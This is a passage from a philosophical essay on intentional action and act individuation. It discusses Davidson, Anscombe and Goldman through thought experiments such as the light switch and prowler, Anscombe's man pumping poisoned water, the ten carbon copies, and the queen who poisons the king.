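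This seems right, but it depends on how we understand "cause". The officer presumably walked up to the panel on purpose, and if he had stayed away he would not have fallen against the button. If his walking there was a cause of the sinking, then by Davidson's formula he caused the sinking after all. The man with the jogged hand likewise picked up his cup on purpose. To avoid counting these outcomes as things they did, we have to distinguish what an act causes from what it merely makes possible. We do this easily in conversation, by blaming the wave or the person who jogged the man's hand, but Davidson's formula provides no way to draw the distinction.

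### Tripping over the rug

Anscombe (2005), in *Action, Intention and 'Double Effect'*, worries that Davidson's criterion counts too many things as actions. Suppose a man is intentionally crossing a room and trips over the edge of the carpet. If every part of his intentional crossing is intentional under that description, then so is the tripping, and the criterion makes it an action, which Davidson did not want. In a variant that Bayne (2007) discusses in *Anscombe's Critique of Chisholm's Theory of Agency*, the man also wrinkles the rug as he trips.

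Davidson had already denied in "Agency" that the tripping is part of the man's intentional progress. An intentional movement caused the man to trip, so he tripped himself. Tripping himself was an action, though not an intentional one, but the tripping that resulted is a separate event.

This may not be enough. An effect of one part of a walk can be another part of the same walk, since each step helps to bring about the next. Davidson could instead deny that every part of an intentional progress is intentional. A speaker who hiccups halfway through a lecture gives the lecture on purpose, but she does not hiccup on purpose. The same goes for the stumble. Anscombe's objection assumes that the parts are intentional because the whole is. She introduces this assumption with an "if", and Davidson need not accept it.

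Davidson needs a different answer for the wrinkled rug. He can accept that wrinkling it was an action, because the man's step caused him to trip and his tripping wrinkled the rug. Bayne agrees that Davidson can reply this way, and adds that the man could say "I ought to have been more careful", which would make little sense if he had not done the wrinkling.

This answer also applies to the officer. Suppose there is no wave, and he trips over his own feet and falls against the button, firing the torpedo. He tripped himself, as the man on the rug did, so by the accordion effect he sank the *Bismarck*. This is not obviously wrong, though some people will find it hard to believe. If the navy held an inquiry, it would certainly want to know whether he fell because of a wave or because he was not looking where he was going.

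Anscombe also complains that Davidson's account leaves out omissions, which she thinks are often actions. Alvarez and Hyman would not see this as a fault, because they hold that refraining from something can be intentional without being an action.

### Explaining a side-effect

The man's wish for light does not rationalize his alerting the prowler, so if we want to know why he did that, we have to explain it in another way. Davidson describes two kinds of explanation that we can combine. If Smith set his house on fire to collect the insurance, we explain his act by one of its causes, his desire for the money. We can also explain the blaze by what Smith did to cause it, such as setting fire to the bedding.

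To explain a side-effect, we can therefore give the agent's reason for the act as he intended it, and then describe how the act led to the outcome. Often we also want to know why the prospect of the outcome did not stop him. Here is how this works for three outcomes:

| Outcome | Reason for the act as intended | How the act led to the outcome | Why the prospect did not stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
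| The prowler takes alarm | The man wanted to turn on the light | The prowler saw the light and realized somebody was home | The man did not know there was a prowler |
| The *Bismarck* sinks | The officer wanted to sink the *Tirpitz* | The torpedo hit the ship in his sights | He thought it was the *Tirpitz* |
| The considerate neighbour wakes | The man wanted a clean house and an annoyed neighbour on the other side | The noise of the vacuum cleaner came through the wall | He thought it was worth it |

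The reason in the second column explains why the man flipped the switch, and it is the kind of attitude and belief that Davidson describes in C1. The third column contains ordinary facts about light, windows and prowlers, which would be the same whatever the man wanted. If somebody jogs a man's hand and he spills his coffee, the second column is empty and the explanation starts with the jog.

The last column matters only if the outcome might have stopped the agent. When the man moved his finger, he also moved some molecules of air. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought moving the molecules was not something such a man does, while Davidson thought it was. Whoever is right, we don't wonder why the prospect of moving some air didn't stop him.

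The prospect of an outcome may not deter someone for several reasons. He may be ignorant of it, as the man at the switch was. He may be inattentive, perhaps because he saw a torch moving in the garden a minute ago but is now thinking only about his keys. Or he may be indifferent, knowing that the light will alert the prowler and not caring. The man with the vacuum cleaner is not wholly indifferent, since he is sorry for his neighbour, but he does not care enough to put off the cleaning. These differences affect how much we blame people and what would have changed their behaviour. Telling the ignorant man about the prowler might have made him leave the light off, but telling the indifferent man would have made no difference.

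If an officer sinks the *Bismarck* thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, his mistake explains why he did not sink the *Bismarck* intentionally, but not why he fired. Both ships were German battleships, so he would probably have been just as glad to sink either one, and he would have fired even if he had known which ship it was. If the ship had been a hospital ship, his mistake would probably have explained both why he fired and why he did not sink it intentionally.

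The same is true of the man at the switch. Suppose he would have crept to the telephone in the dark if he had known about the prowler. Then his ignorance explains why he went ahead and turned on the light. If he would have turned it on anyway, his ignorance explains only why he did not alert the prowler knowingly. So to explain the alerting fully, we need to know something about his attitude to prowlers, even though it did not influence what he did.

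### The gunman and the wild pigs

In the cases so far, the outcome was not what the agent wanted. But an agent can also get the outcome he wanted without bringing it about intentionally. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson borrows an example from Daniel Bennett. A gunman shoots at a man, meaning to kill him, and misses badly, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death.

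The gunman fired on purpose and his shot caused the death, so by the accordion effect he killed the man. He also wanted to kill him, and that desire caused him to fire. But it seems wrong to say that he killed the man *intentionally* by means of the pigs, when he had no idea they were there. The same thing could happen with the light switch. Suppose the man knows about the prowler and flips the switch to scare him away with the light, but the bulb explodes and the prowler runs away from the bang. The man scared the prowler away, but not in a way he had any control over.

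These cases involve deviant causal chains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cases like the gunman's "secondary deviance", because something goes wrong between an action and its outcome. In "primary deviance", something goes wrong between the agent's mind and his body, so he does not act, as with the climber who is unnerved into letting go of the rope.

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed that the outcome must come about in roughly the way the agent reasoned that it would. The gunman thought that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, and that the bullet would hit the man and kill him. His reasoning did not include the pigs. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser similarly require that the outcome follow the agent's plan.

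This handles the pigs and the exploding bulb well, but it is hard to say how closely the outcome has to follow the plan. If the gunman aims at the heart and hits the head, he has surely still killed his victim intentionally. It is less clear if the bullet misses, bounces off a rock and hits the man. If his only plan was to fire the gun and hope that the man would somehow die, a death caused by the pigs would still fit it. We could reply that this is a hope and not a plan, but then we need to know how detailed a plan has to be.

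A plan can also succeed by luck. Suppose someone who has never played golf tries for a hole in one, and the ball lands on the green and rolls into the hole exactly as she imagined. We may hesitate to say that she did this intentionally. Quillien, in *Luck and Intentional Action*, proposes that people judge an outcome intentional when they think the agent's desire for it did a lot to bring it about. When the outcome is largely up to chance, they see the desire as only a weak cause. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, report experiments supporting the view that the kind of luck that prevents people from knowing something can also prevent them from doing something intentionally.

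Quillien's proposal might explain why the pigs seem to make a difference, since the gunman's wish would not normally have led to the man's death in this way. But suppose a shot in that valley always sends the pigs down the same narrow path, and the victim always stands on it. The gunman's wish would then lead to the death quite reliably. If the gunman knew nothing about the pigs, it would still seem wrong to say that he killed the man intentionally. So what the agent expected to happen seems to matter, as well as how likely the outcome was.

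Davidson was unsure whether Armstrong's answer could work for the gunman, but he thought a similar answer was hopeless for the climber. The climber may have reasoned that loosening his grip would rid him of the other man, and it does. Appealing to this plan does not help, because the trouble arises before he does anything to carry it out. We could require that the climber's thoughts also make him *want* to loosen his grip. But then we would have to explain how his thoughts must cause this want and how the want must cause his grip to loosen, since either could happen in the wrong way.

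The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other proposals. Some philosophers require that the agent's movements be sensitive to what he needs to do. If the rope had been sticky, a man who was letting go on purpose would have opened his hand differently, but the unnerved climber would not. Harry Frankfurt held that an agent must guide his movements while he is making them, and thought it a mistake to look only at what comes before an action. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* (Chen, 2025) considers whether the answer lies in how an agent's mind represents the details of a bodily movement. Requiring the agent to be in control seems promising for the climber's case, but philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

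Some take this as a reason to stop defining intentional action by its causes. *Deviant Formal Causation* (2011) examines an alternative inspired by Anscombe, on which an agent's practical thought is part of what makes his behaviour the action it is, rather than an earlier event that sets his body moving. According to the encyclopedia, this kind of account may face a parallel problem.

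## The man who pumps poisoned water

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense used to ask for the agent's reason for acting. She points out that this definition is circular unless we can say what a reason for acting is.

Suppose someone asks "Why did you knock the cup off the table?" and the answer is "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump." This explains what the speaker did but does not give a reason for acting. We can't exclude it just for mentioning an earlier event, since "He killed my father" does that too and can be a man's reason for killing someone. Anscombe therefore approaches the right sense of "Why?" indirectly, by looking at answers that show the question does not apply.

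### Sawing Smith's plank

One of these answers is "I was not aware I was doing that." Anscombe imagines a man sawing a plank. The plank is oak and belongs to Smith, and the saw is squeaking and making a lot of sawdust. The man knows that he is sawing a plank, but he may not know that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith.

If Smith comes in and asks "Why are you sawing my plank?", the man can say that he didn't know it was Smith's. Smith assumed that the man saw some point in sawing Smith's plank, but he could not have seen any point in it without knowing he was doing it, so he has no reason, good or bad, to give for it. Anscombe says that such an answer refuses the question application.

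The answer may be a lie, so it does not prove that the question does not apply. Sometimes the answer is implausible. If the man said he didn't know he was sawing a plank, we would have to guess what he meant, and might conclude that he had never learned the word "plank".

Someone who answers "For no particular reason" still accepts the question "Why?" Anscombe compares this to answering "None" when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket. A man may idly carve his initials on a bench for no particular reason and still do it on purpose. She adds that this answer does not always make sense. We would not understand a man who said he was poisoning a household for no particular reason.

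Anscombe thinks the squeaking may be a separate thing the man with the saw is doing, one part of what is going on that he could fail to notice. But sawing an oak plank is not something he does besides sawing the plank in front of him, even if he doesn't know it is oak. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about Oedipus, who strikes a man intentionally and strikes his father unintentionally, with a single blow.

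### Knowledge without observation

The question "Why?" also fails to apply to involuntary movements. But Anscombe cannot simply say so, because "involuntary" is one of the words she is trying to explain. She turns instead to how people know what their own bodies are doing.

You can usually say whether your knee is bent without looking at it. Anscombe calls this knowledge without observation, and later said she could also have called it knowledge without clues. In a descending lift, you might conclude that you are going down because you feel light and your stomach lurches. According to Anscombe, you do not work out that your knee is bent from a tingle or a pressure in that way. Most people could not say which sensations go with which position of their legs.

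People also know some causes without observation. A man who jumps at a loud bang knows at once that the bang made him jump. But when his leg jerks as he is falling asleep, he knows without observation that it jerked, but not what caused it. Anscombe uses this contrast to distinguish one class of involuntary movements without using the word "involuntary".

Speaks (2004) argues in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* that an agent's ignorance of what she is doing cannot be the only reason the question "Why?" fails to apply. A patient in physical therapy watches in a mirror as a machine moves her arm in circles. She knows her arm is moving, but it would be silly to ask for her reason for moving it. So the question must also fail to apply when the agent knows what is happening only by observing it.

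He gives another problem case, a person falling over from dizziness. The person can feel that she is falling, and perhaps that dizziness is the cause, but she is not falling intentionally. Anscombe could reply that this is like jumping at the face in the window. She recognizes that people can know the cause of a movement without observation when the cause is not a reason, and she spends several further sections of the book distinguishing such causes from reasons. So knowledge without observation is not enough to define intentional action, and she does not claim that it is.

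Speaks also doubts that this knowledge could *make* an action intentional. If we ask how a man knows without looking that he is walking to the refrigerator, a natural answer is that he is doing it intentionally. If so, the knowledge depends on the intention, not the other way round. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the knowledge and the intention always occur together.

### From the arm to the poison

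In Anscombe's main example, a man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Somebody else has contaminated the source with a slow poison, which nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. The house belongs to party chiefs who live there with their families. The chiefs control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has calculated that if the chiefs die, good men will come to power and govern well, and he has told the man at the pump all of this.

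If we ask the man why he is moving his arm up and down, he will say that he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he will say that he is filling the cistern, and if we ask why he is doing that, he will say that he is poisoning the people in the house. This gives us four descriptions:

- A: moving his arm up and down
- B: operating the pump
- C: replenishing the water supply
- D: poisoning the inhabitants

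Each answer gives his reason for what he was doing as we first described it, and also describes what he is doing in a new way. Anscombe calls this the A–D order. B is his intention in doing A, C in doing B, and D in doing C, but D is also his intention in doing A or B. She concludes that he performs one action with four descriptions. We can say that he has four intentions, or mention only the last, which includes the others.

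The order has a direction, since going from D back to A means asking "How?" instead of "Why?". The man is poisoning the household by filling the cistern, and filling the cistern by working the pump. Similarly, in the light-switch case, turning on the light is how the man illuminated the room, not why he did it.

The order also depends on circumstances. Moving an arm up and down is pumping only if the hand is holding a pump handle, and pumping fills the cistern only if the pipe is sound. If the pipe has burst, the man may still be pumping *in order to* fill the cistern, as long as he doesn't know it has burst. But if we tell him, and he agrees that no water will reach the house yet still says he is pumping to fill the cistern, we can't accept his answer. Anscombe holds that nobody can do one thing in order to bring about another while granting that the other won't happen.

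We can go on asking "Why?" after D. The man may say that he is poisoning the chiefs to bring good men into power, and that he wants good men in power so that everyone can have a good life. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a chain can often be extended into the future. His answers still give his reasons, but they no longer describe what he is doing at the pump. Good men can come to power only after the chiefs die and much political work is done, and he may be at home when that happens.

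It is hard to say where the descriptions of his present action stop. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, an online essay for students, counts "saving the lives of hundreds" as something he is doing intentionally while he pumps. This sounds a little premature, though we readily say that he is poisoning the household before anyone has drunk the water. Anscombe asks when he poisons them, a difficult question for anyone who identifies the poisoning with the movement of his arm.

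The reasons come to an end too, because Anscombe thinks we can keep asking what someone wants a thing for only until he tells us what is desirable about it. If the man says he wants people to have a good life, it makes no sense to ask what he wants that for. We can still object that pumping poisoned water is a bad way to achieve it, or that he has forgotten about the children in the house.

### Shadows, clicks and worn shoes

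Many true descriptions of the man fall outside the A–D order. Muscles with Latin names are contracting in his arm, and his nerve fibres are producing substances that interest physiologists. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one position the shadow looks like a face peering out. The pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. He is also wearing out the soles of his shoes.

If he has never heard of the substances in his nerves, he can refuse the question "Why are you producing them?" by saying that he didn't know he was. The same goes for the shadow if he hasn't seen it. If he has noticed the clicking, as he probably has, he can't give that answer, but he may say that the pump just does that. This is not a reason for making the noise, so by Anscombe's test he doesn't make it intentionally, although he knows about it. Similarly, he may know that standing at a pump all day is bad for his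 shoes, and even regret it, without wearing them out intentionally.

The muscles are less straightforward. In "Agency", Davidson argues that a man who raises his arm intends to do whatever his body has to do to make the arm go up. That includes contracting his muscles, so he intends and knows about the contractions under *that* description, even if he can't name a single muscle. This is consistent with Anscombe's test. "Why are you doing whatever it takes to move your arm?" is an odd question, but the man at the pump could answer it. Unless he had studied anatomy, he could not answer if the question used the muscles' Latin names.

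Suppose he also varies his strokes, for fun, so that the pump clicks out a tune. Beating out the rhythm is then intentional, but it does not belong between A and D, because he isn't doing it to fill the cistern. So an action's intentional descriptions do not have to form a single series. Here they branch at the movement of his arm, much as someone can flip a switch both to get light and to scare a prowler.

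### The man who only wants his pay

In another version, pumping water for the house is the man's ordinary job. He finds out about the poison and keeps pumping. When we ask why he is poisoning the household, he says he doesn't care about that, he is only doing his job and wants his pay.

He can't claim that he was unaware of the poison, but he hasn't given a reason for poisoning anyone either, so his answer isn't the kind Anscombe uses to define intentional action. She therefore accepts that he intentionally replenishes the water supply, and knows he is replenishing it with poison, but does not intentionally poison the household. He does A, B and C as before, but he now does C to earn his wages instead of to do D.

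The man is still seriously to blame, whether or not he intends the deaths, because he knows that his work is killing a houseful of people and he could simply stop. The doctrine of double effect addresses how much the difference between intending deaths and only foreseeing them matters morally.

A more immediate worry is that it seems too easy for him to avoid intending the poisoning. If "I only want my pay" settles the matter, then the man in the first version, who wants good men in power, could tell himself while pumping that he means only to help them and doesn't intend the poisoning. Anscombe thinks it absurd that a person could decide what he intends by making such a speech to himself. Poisoning the chiefs is this man's means of putting the good men in power, and he can't adopt a means to his end and then deny that he intends it.

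She applies the same reasoning to a man who really cares only about money. Suppose the poisoner hires a man other than the regular pumper to pump the poisoned water, and he takes the job knowing the water is poisoned. He too says he only wants his pay. But he earns it by pumping poisoned water, so "to get the pay" is a good answer to "Why are you pumping poisoned water?", and he pumps it intentionally. He could sincerely deny that he was intentionally pumping poisoned water if he were cheating the poisoner, for instance by adding something to the water that he believed was an antidote.

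The regular pumper and the hired man make the same movements, know the same facts and want the same thing, and they may even say the same words to themselves. But the regular pumper would get his wages even if the water were clean, whereas the hired man is being paid to deliver the poison. The hired man might insist that he was paid to pump poisoned water and not to kill anybody. That claim is harder to answer, because it depends on how finely a person may divide his means.

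Anscombe gives some weight to what a man says about his intentions. Suppose the regular pumper also hates the chiefs. He may be the only one who can tell us whether he is pumping just for his wages or partly to see them dead. But we can ask him only because both answers fit what he is doing.

Anscombe takes these cases to support a more general claim, that to find out about a man's intentions we should look first at what physically takes place and not at the contents of his mind. Speaks objects that this may confuse how we find out about intentions with what they are. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons do not depend on the blips. Someone who thinks that intentions are states of mind can therefore accept everything Anscombe says about the hired man. He has a plan to get money by pumping poisoned water, and that plan is in his mind whatever he mutters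 to himself. The example shows that the muttering is not his intention, but not that his intention is something other than a state of mind.

### Ten carbon copies

If the question "Why?" does not apply to something a person doesn't know he is doing, then nobody can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, calls this Anscombe's famous thesis and says its most influential criticism came from Davidson's essay "Intending".

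Davidson's counterexample, which also appears in "Agency", is a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He presses hard with his pen so that the writing will go through the layers of carbon paper and onto every sheet. He can't see the last copy and doubts that it is legible, but suppose that it is. Davidson thinks that the man is making ten copies intentionally, though the man knows only that he is trying to.

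Anscombe's defenders can reply that whether the man knows he is making ten copies depends on what he can do if the last copy is faint. Normally, he can lift the sheets and look, and if the writing has not come through, he can go over it again or start with fresh paper. "He is making ten copies" can be true before there are ten copies, just as "he is baking a cake" can be true before there is a cake, so a faint first attempt does not make it false. The man may well know that he is making ten copies, even if he doesn't know whether this stroke has reached the last sheet.

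Suppose he has only one attempt. He must write his name once, hand over the sheets without looking and leave. He doesn't know that he is making ten copies. But it is also less clear that he makes them intentionally if he succeeds, especially if ten is more than the pen can usually manage. He may be more like a novice golfer who gets a hole in one.

This reply deals well with ordinary copying, but it does not work for every case in which someone has only one attempt. Imagine that an archer who hits the target nine times out of ten has one arrow left. She aims carefully, doubts herself and hits the target. Most people would say that she hit it intentionally, though she did not know that she would and could not correct the arrow in flight. Anscombe's defenders could say that she knew only that she was shooting at the target, and that this is all she did intentionally, but that seems to give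 a good archer too little credit.

Speaks discusses a weaker proposal by the philosopher Kieran Setiya. If someone does something intentionally, he must believe he is doing at least one of the things he is doing. The man making copies believes that he is writing and pressing hard, and the archer believes that she is shooting. In "Agency", Davidson similarly suggests that an agent must know what he is doing under some description.

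This could hardly satisfy Anscombe, because she wanted to know which descriptions an action is intentional under. As Speaks points out, we can't use the weaker principle to find out. The man at the light switch satisfies it because he believes that he is flipping a switch, but that doesn't help us decide whether he alerts the prowler intentionally.

Anscombe also argues that an agent's knowledge of what he is doing differs from an observer's. She imagines a man going round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective who follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, his mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's record. A man who thinks he is making ten copies but makes nine is like the shopper, because his mistake is in the copying.

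This difference is real, but it does not answer Davidson. A shopping list does not give the shopper knowledge of what is in the basket, especially when the two don't match. Anscombe raises this problem later in *Intention*, where she describes a man who directs a project without seeing it and asks how he can know what is being done if nobody carries out his orders.

### "Under a Description"

Anscombe's way of talking about actions spread quickly, and by 1979 she thought people were misunderstanding it. She replied to several of them in her paper "Under a Description".

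Anscombe says that "under the description *d*" belongs with the predicate. Some had taken "my action under the description *d*" to be the name of a special object, which raises the question of how that object is related to the action itself. Suppose someone puts a book down on a table without noticing a puddle of ink there. His action is intentional under the description "putting the book down on the table" and unintentional under the description "putting the book down on a puddle of ink". The subject in both cases is his action. Similarly, she says, a man can receive one salary in one capacity and a second salary in another without being two men.

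This also explains why her view is compatible with Leibniz's law. Socrates is taller than Theaetetus and not taller than Plato, and nobody thinks that he must therefore be two people. "Taller than Theaetetus" and "taller than Plato" are different predicates, and so are "intentional under *d*" and "intentional under *e*". If *a* and *b* are the same action, the law requires only this:

*a* is intentional under *d* ↔ *b* is intentional under *d*

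The man's putting the book on the table and his putting it on the ink both satisfy this because they are the same action, which is intentional under the first description but not under the second.

The phrase "under a description" does not go with every predicate. Anscombe could make no sense of something *happening* under one description and not under another. If the man put the book on the ink, that happened however we describe it. But people can know, want or explain what happened under one description and not under another.

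Another objection is that animals without language can have intentions, so intentions can't depend on descriptions. Anscombe imagines a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed, but the twig is smeared with birdlime, a sticky substance for catching birds. The bird meant to land on the twig, but it did not mean to land on birdlime. We describe the same landing in two ways, and the bird does not need to have any thoughts about those descriptions.

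Others asked Anscombe what *the* action is that has all these descriptions, as though it had to be something underneath them. She answers that we can give any of the descriptions. She also denies needing a theory of when events are identical. We don't need a theory of personal identity to say that the author of *David Copperfield* was the author of *Bleak House*, and a theory that denied it would be a bad one. She thinks the same holds for saying that putting the book on the table was putting it on the ink. Alvin Goldman rejects this comparison and counts these as separate actions.

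Anscombe agrees with Davidson that the executioner of Charles I did not have to do anything more to kill the king after cutting off his head. But she disagrees with Davidson on two other points about events. He had suggested that events are identical if they have the same causes and effects. Anscombe thinks this is true but not very useful, because anyone who thinks there are two actions will also say they have different causes or effects.

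Davidson also treats many adverbs as describing events. On his analysis, "He bought it with cash" means that there was an event that was his buying it, and that this event was with cash. Anscombe objects with the case of a man who pays cash for something and thereby bribes a judge, who is the seller's brother. The purchase and the bribe are one action. If that action was "with cash", it seems to follow that he bribed the judge with cash, which he did not. "With cash" describes how he made the purchase, and we can't detach it from the verb. The objection is awkward for Davidson because it relies on a claim he shares with Anscombe, that one action can be both a purchase and a bribe.

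### Reasons and mental causes

Their best-known disagreement is about whether reasons are causes. Anscombe accepts that thoughts and perceptions can cause people to do things. When a face at the window makes a man jump, she calls the face a "mental cause". Mental causes can also lead to voluntary behaviour, as when someone walks up and down because a military band excites him. But she denies that a motive is a cause, and she thinks mental causes matter little for understanding intention.

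She supports the distinction by asking when someone would have to withdraw his answer. If a man says he attacked another because "he killed my father", and then learns that the other man never harmed his father, he must withdraw this reason or put "I thought" in front of it. But if someone says he knocked a cup over because a face at the window made him jump, he need not change his account when he learns that it was only the postman, since a harmless face can startle him as well as a dangerous one.

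Anscombe admits that the distinction between reasons and causes is often blurred. If a guest hangs his hat on a peg because his host told him to, it is hard to say whether the host's words were a reason or a cause, and there is usually no point in trying. She wants to distinguish the clear cases.

Davidson could accept her distinction and still hold that reasons are causes of a particular kind. The avenger's belief that the other man killed his father can both cause the attack and be open to correction in a way that a sudden start is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not clear that Anscombe held all the views Davidson attacked in arguing that reasons are causes.

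But he would press her about the regular pumper who hates the chiefs. If this man is pumping only for his wages, he raises the same problem as Larry, who went to the barber for the haircut and not for the cream soda. Anscombe would ask the pumper why he is pumping and consider whether his answer fits the rest of what he does. This may be the best way to find out his reason, but it does not explain what makes his answer true.

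The difficulty is greater if he deceives himself. He might sincerely say he is pumping to rid the world of the chiefs, but walk away as soon as the wages stopped. Speaks thinks such cases refute the claim that people always know why they are doing what they intentionally do. Anscombe allows that a man can be sincere about his motive and still be wrong, and that he and others may come to see this by considering various things about him. But she can't explain the mistake as Davidson would, by saying the man is wrong about which motive caused him to act. The mismatch between his answer and his behaviour seems to be evidence of the mistake rather than the mistake itself.

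## The queen who poisons the king: one action or several?

Davidson's fullest argument for the one-action view, which he shares with Anscombe, comes near the end of "Agency". A queen moves her hand to pour poison into the king's ear, and the king dies. Davidson asks how her moving her hand is related to her killing the king.

### Nothing left for the queen to do

If moving her hand and killing the king were two actions, and the first caused the second, then the queen caused herself to kill the king by moving her hand. Davidson finds this absurd. The movement of her hand was enough to cause the king's death. Once she had poured the poison she only had to wait, so a further action would have had no point. She wanted the king dead, but she had no reason to want to cause herself to kill him.

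Someone might say instead that the killing is a longer event, which begins when the queen moves her hand and ends when the king dies. Davidson asks why we should put the movement and the death together, and the answer has to be that the movement caused the death. But then, in moving her hand, the queen was already doing something that caused his death. The rest of the argument is a series of identities:

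1. The queen's moving her hand was her doing something that caused the king's death.
2. Her doing something that caused his death was her causing his death.
3. Her causing his death was her killing him.
4. Therefore, her moving her hand was her killing him.

An opponent will probably reject line 2 and say that causing a death isn't over until the death occurs. Davidson thinks this confuses a feature of the description with a feature of the event. "Killing the king" mentions the king's death, but the death need not be part of the event it describes. Similarly, "the king's widow" mentions the king, but he is not part of her.

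Davidson calls an action primitive if the agent does not do it by doing something else. The queen kills the king by pouring poison and pours the poison by moving her hand, but she does not move her hand by doing anything else. If the killing is the same action as the hand movement, and everything else people do is also the same action as some bodily movement, then all actions are primitive. This leads Davidson to say that "we never do more than move our bodies" and that nature does the rest.

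In 1979 he added a footnote warning that this sentence is misleading out of context. He accepts that people build dams and murder each other, but holds that when we say so, we are describing movements of their bodies by what those movements cause. He also uses "movement" broadly, to include standing still and perhaps deciding something or doing a sum in one's head, though he sets mental acts aside as difficult.

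Tying a shoelace seems to be a counterexample to the view that our actions are just bodily movements. Most people can't make the right finger movements without a lace, or say what the movements are, so it is hard to see how tying a lace could be just moving the fingers. Davidson replies that you do know your movements under one description, "moving my fingers in just the way it takes to tie my laces", which describes only the finger movements even though it mentions the laces.

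### Goldman's objections

The philosopher Alvin Goldman attacked the one-action view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). Most of his objections apply Leibniz's law to cases in which two supposedly identical acts seem to differ. Both *Act individuation and basic acts* and Pfeifer's *Actions and Other Events* (1989) go through his arguments.

One objection to the one-action view is about effects. Suppose John plays the piano, which wakes Smith and puts Jones to sleep. On this view, his playing the piano and his putting Jones to sleep are the same action, so they have the same effects. His playing causes Smith to wake up, but it seems false that his putting Jones to sleep does. This is especially awkward for Davidson, who identifies events by their causes and effects.

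Causes raise a similar problem. John is tense, and when the telephone rings he answers with a loud "Hello". His tension caused him to say it loudly, but it doesn't seem to have caused him to say "Hello", which he would have said anyway. So Goldman thinks that John's saying "Hello" and his saying it loudly are different acts.

Goldman also points to the word "by". The man turned on the light by flipping the switch, but he did not flip the switch by turning on the light. Nor did he turn on the light by turning on the light. If the flipping and the turning on were one act, it is hard to see how "by" could relate them in only one direction, since nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself.

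The most troublesome objection is about time. In Pfeifer's example, Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies at midnight. Alvin dies twelve hours after Donald shoots him, but it sounds wrong to say that he dies twelve hours after Donald kills him. The killing seems to last longer than the shooting, and if it does, they are not the same event.

### Acts as instances of properties

Goldman's own account, the many-actions view, begins with the idea that in saying what somebody does we ascribe a property to him. Mowing the lawn is a property John can have at a certain time, much as being six feet tall is. A particular act is an agent's having such a property at a time. Pfeifer borrows a notation from Jaegwon Kim, who holds a similar view of events, and writes [x, P, t] for x's having the property P at time t. Acts are then identical under this condition:

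[x, P, t] = [y, Q, t′] ↔ x = y, P = Q and t = t′

Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, since people sometimes flip a switch when the bulb is dead. So the man at the switch performs at least two acts. Illuminating the room and alerting the prowler bring the total to four, and there are many more, such as flipping the switch with a finger and flipping it at eight o'clock.

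Critics complain that Goldman counts far too many acts for one movement of a finger. Goldman replies that Davidson also accepts that there was a flipping, a turning on and an alerting, and that they disagree only about how many things these are. That is a fair reply, but Goldman still has to explain why the acts go together so closely. Davidson can explain this by saying that they are identical. Goldman says that one act *generates* another, and distinguishes four ways this happens. Generation can't be causation, because flipping the switch causes the light to go on but does not cause the man to turn it on.

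| Kind of generation | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The act has an effect, and the generated act consists in the agent's causing that effect | Closing the door generates preventing a fly from coming in |
| Conventional | A rule makes the act count as the generated act | Extending an arm out of a car window generates signalling for a turn |
| Simple | The circumstances are enough, without a rule or an effect | Jumping 6 feet 3 inches generates outjumping George, who has just jumped 6 feet |
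| Augmentation | The generated act adds a manner or circumstance | Running a mile generates running it at eight miles an hour |

Goldman draws acts as circles joined by lines, which form a tree with a bodily movement at the bottom. In the light-switch case, the man's moving his finger generates his flipping the switch, which generates his turning on the light, and so on up to his alerting the prowler. A tree can branch, as it does if Donald both avenges himself and does the right thing by killing Alvin, but does neither of these by doing the other. Pfeifer adds that if Donald whistles "Dixie" as he fires, the whistling belongs to a separate tree.

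Pfeifer doubts that causal generation shows the acts to be distinct. Donald's killing Alvin is supposed to consist in his causing Alvin's death. But his pulling the trigger also caused Alvin's death, so it is unclear what makes the killing a different act. I think Goldman can answer that the trigger-pulling caused the death, whereas the killing is Donald's having the property of causing it. But this makes acts very much like facts, and nobody disputes that the fact that Donald pulled the trigger is different from the fact that he killed Alvin. Davidson is counting happenings, so he and Goldman may not be counting the same sort of thing.

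### What Davidson can say in reply

Davidson can answer an argument from Leibniz's law in two ways. He can deny the alleged difference in properties, or say that the sentence creates an intensional context, where the law does not apply. Anscombe's "Under a Description" makes a related point about the word "intentional".

Davidson has to give the first kind of answer to the pianist example, because he thinks that an event's effects do not depend on how we describe it. So he must accept that John's putting Jones to sleep caused Smith to wake up. This sounds wrong because it suggests that Jones's falling asleep woke Smith. The oddness disappears if we say "the performance that put Jones to sleep woke Smith", even though this still identifies what John did by its effect on Jones. Goldman could also accept that sentence by taking the performance to be the playing, so it does not refute him. But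 it does suggest that the problem may lie in the wording.

The loud "Hello" is harder, because we can't separate the loudness from the act as we could a later effect. Davidson's best reply is that John made one utterance, which was loud and partly caused by his tension. The tension explains why he said "Hello" loudly but not why he said it at all, just as wet hands explain why a man flips a switch with his elbow but not why he flips it. Without the tension, John would still have said "Hello", but it would have been a different, quieter utterance.

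Other cases are easier to treat as intensional. Suppose a gunman misses Smith, who dies of a heart attack brought on by the shot. Smith's weak heart made it possible for the gunman to kill him, but it didn't make it possible for the gunman to pull the trigger. As *Act individuation and basic acts* suggests, Davidson can say that with "possible", as with "necessary", whether a sentence is true can depend on how the act is described.

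Davidson treats "The queen killed the king by pouring poison in his ear" as equivalent to "The queen poured poison in the king's ear, thus causing his death". On this reading of "by", the one-way relation is between the pouring and the death, since the pouring caused the death and not the reverse. This gives no reason to think that the pouring and the *killing* were two events.

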